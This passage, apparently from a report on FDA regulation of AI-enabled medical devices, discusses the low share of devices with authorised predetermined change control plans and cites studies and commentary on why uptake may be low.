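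Few manufacturers use these plans. IntuitionLabs' *FDA approved AI medical devices list*, citing the consultancy Innolitics, puts the share of new AI devices with an authorised plan at 10.2% by 2025. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices* reports on a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who studied devices from 2023 to 2025 and called the low uptake a "missed opportunity". The figures don't show whether manufacturers find the plans too demanding, because some companies may have had no updates to plan and the final guidance came out only in December 2024.
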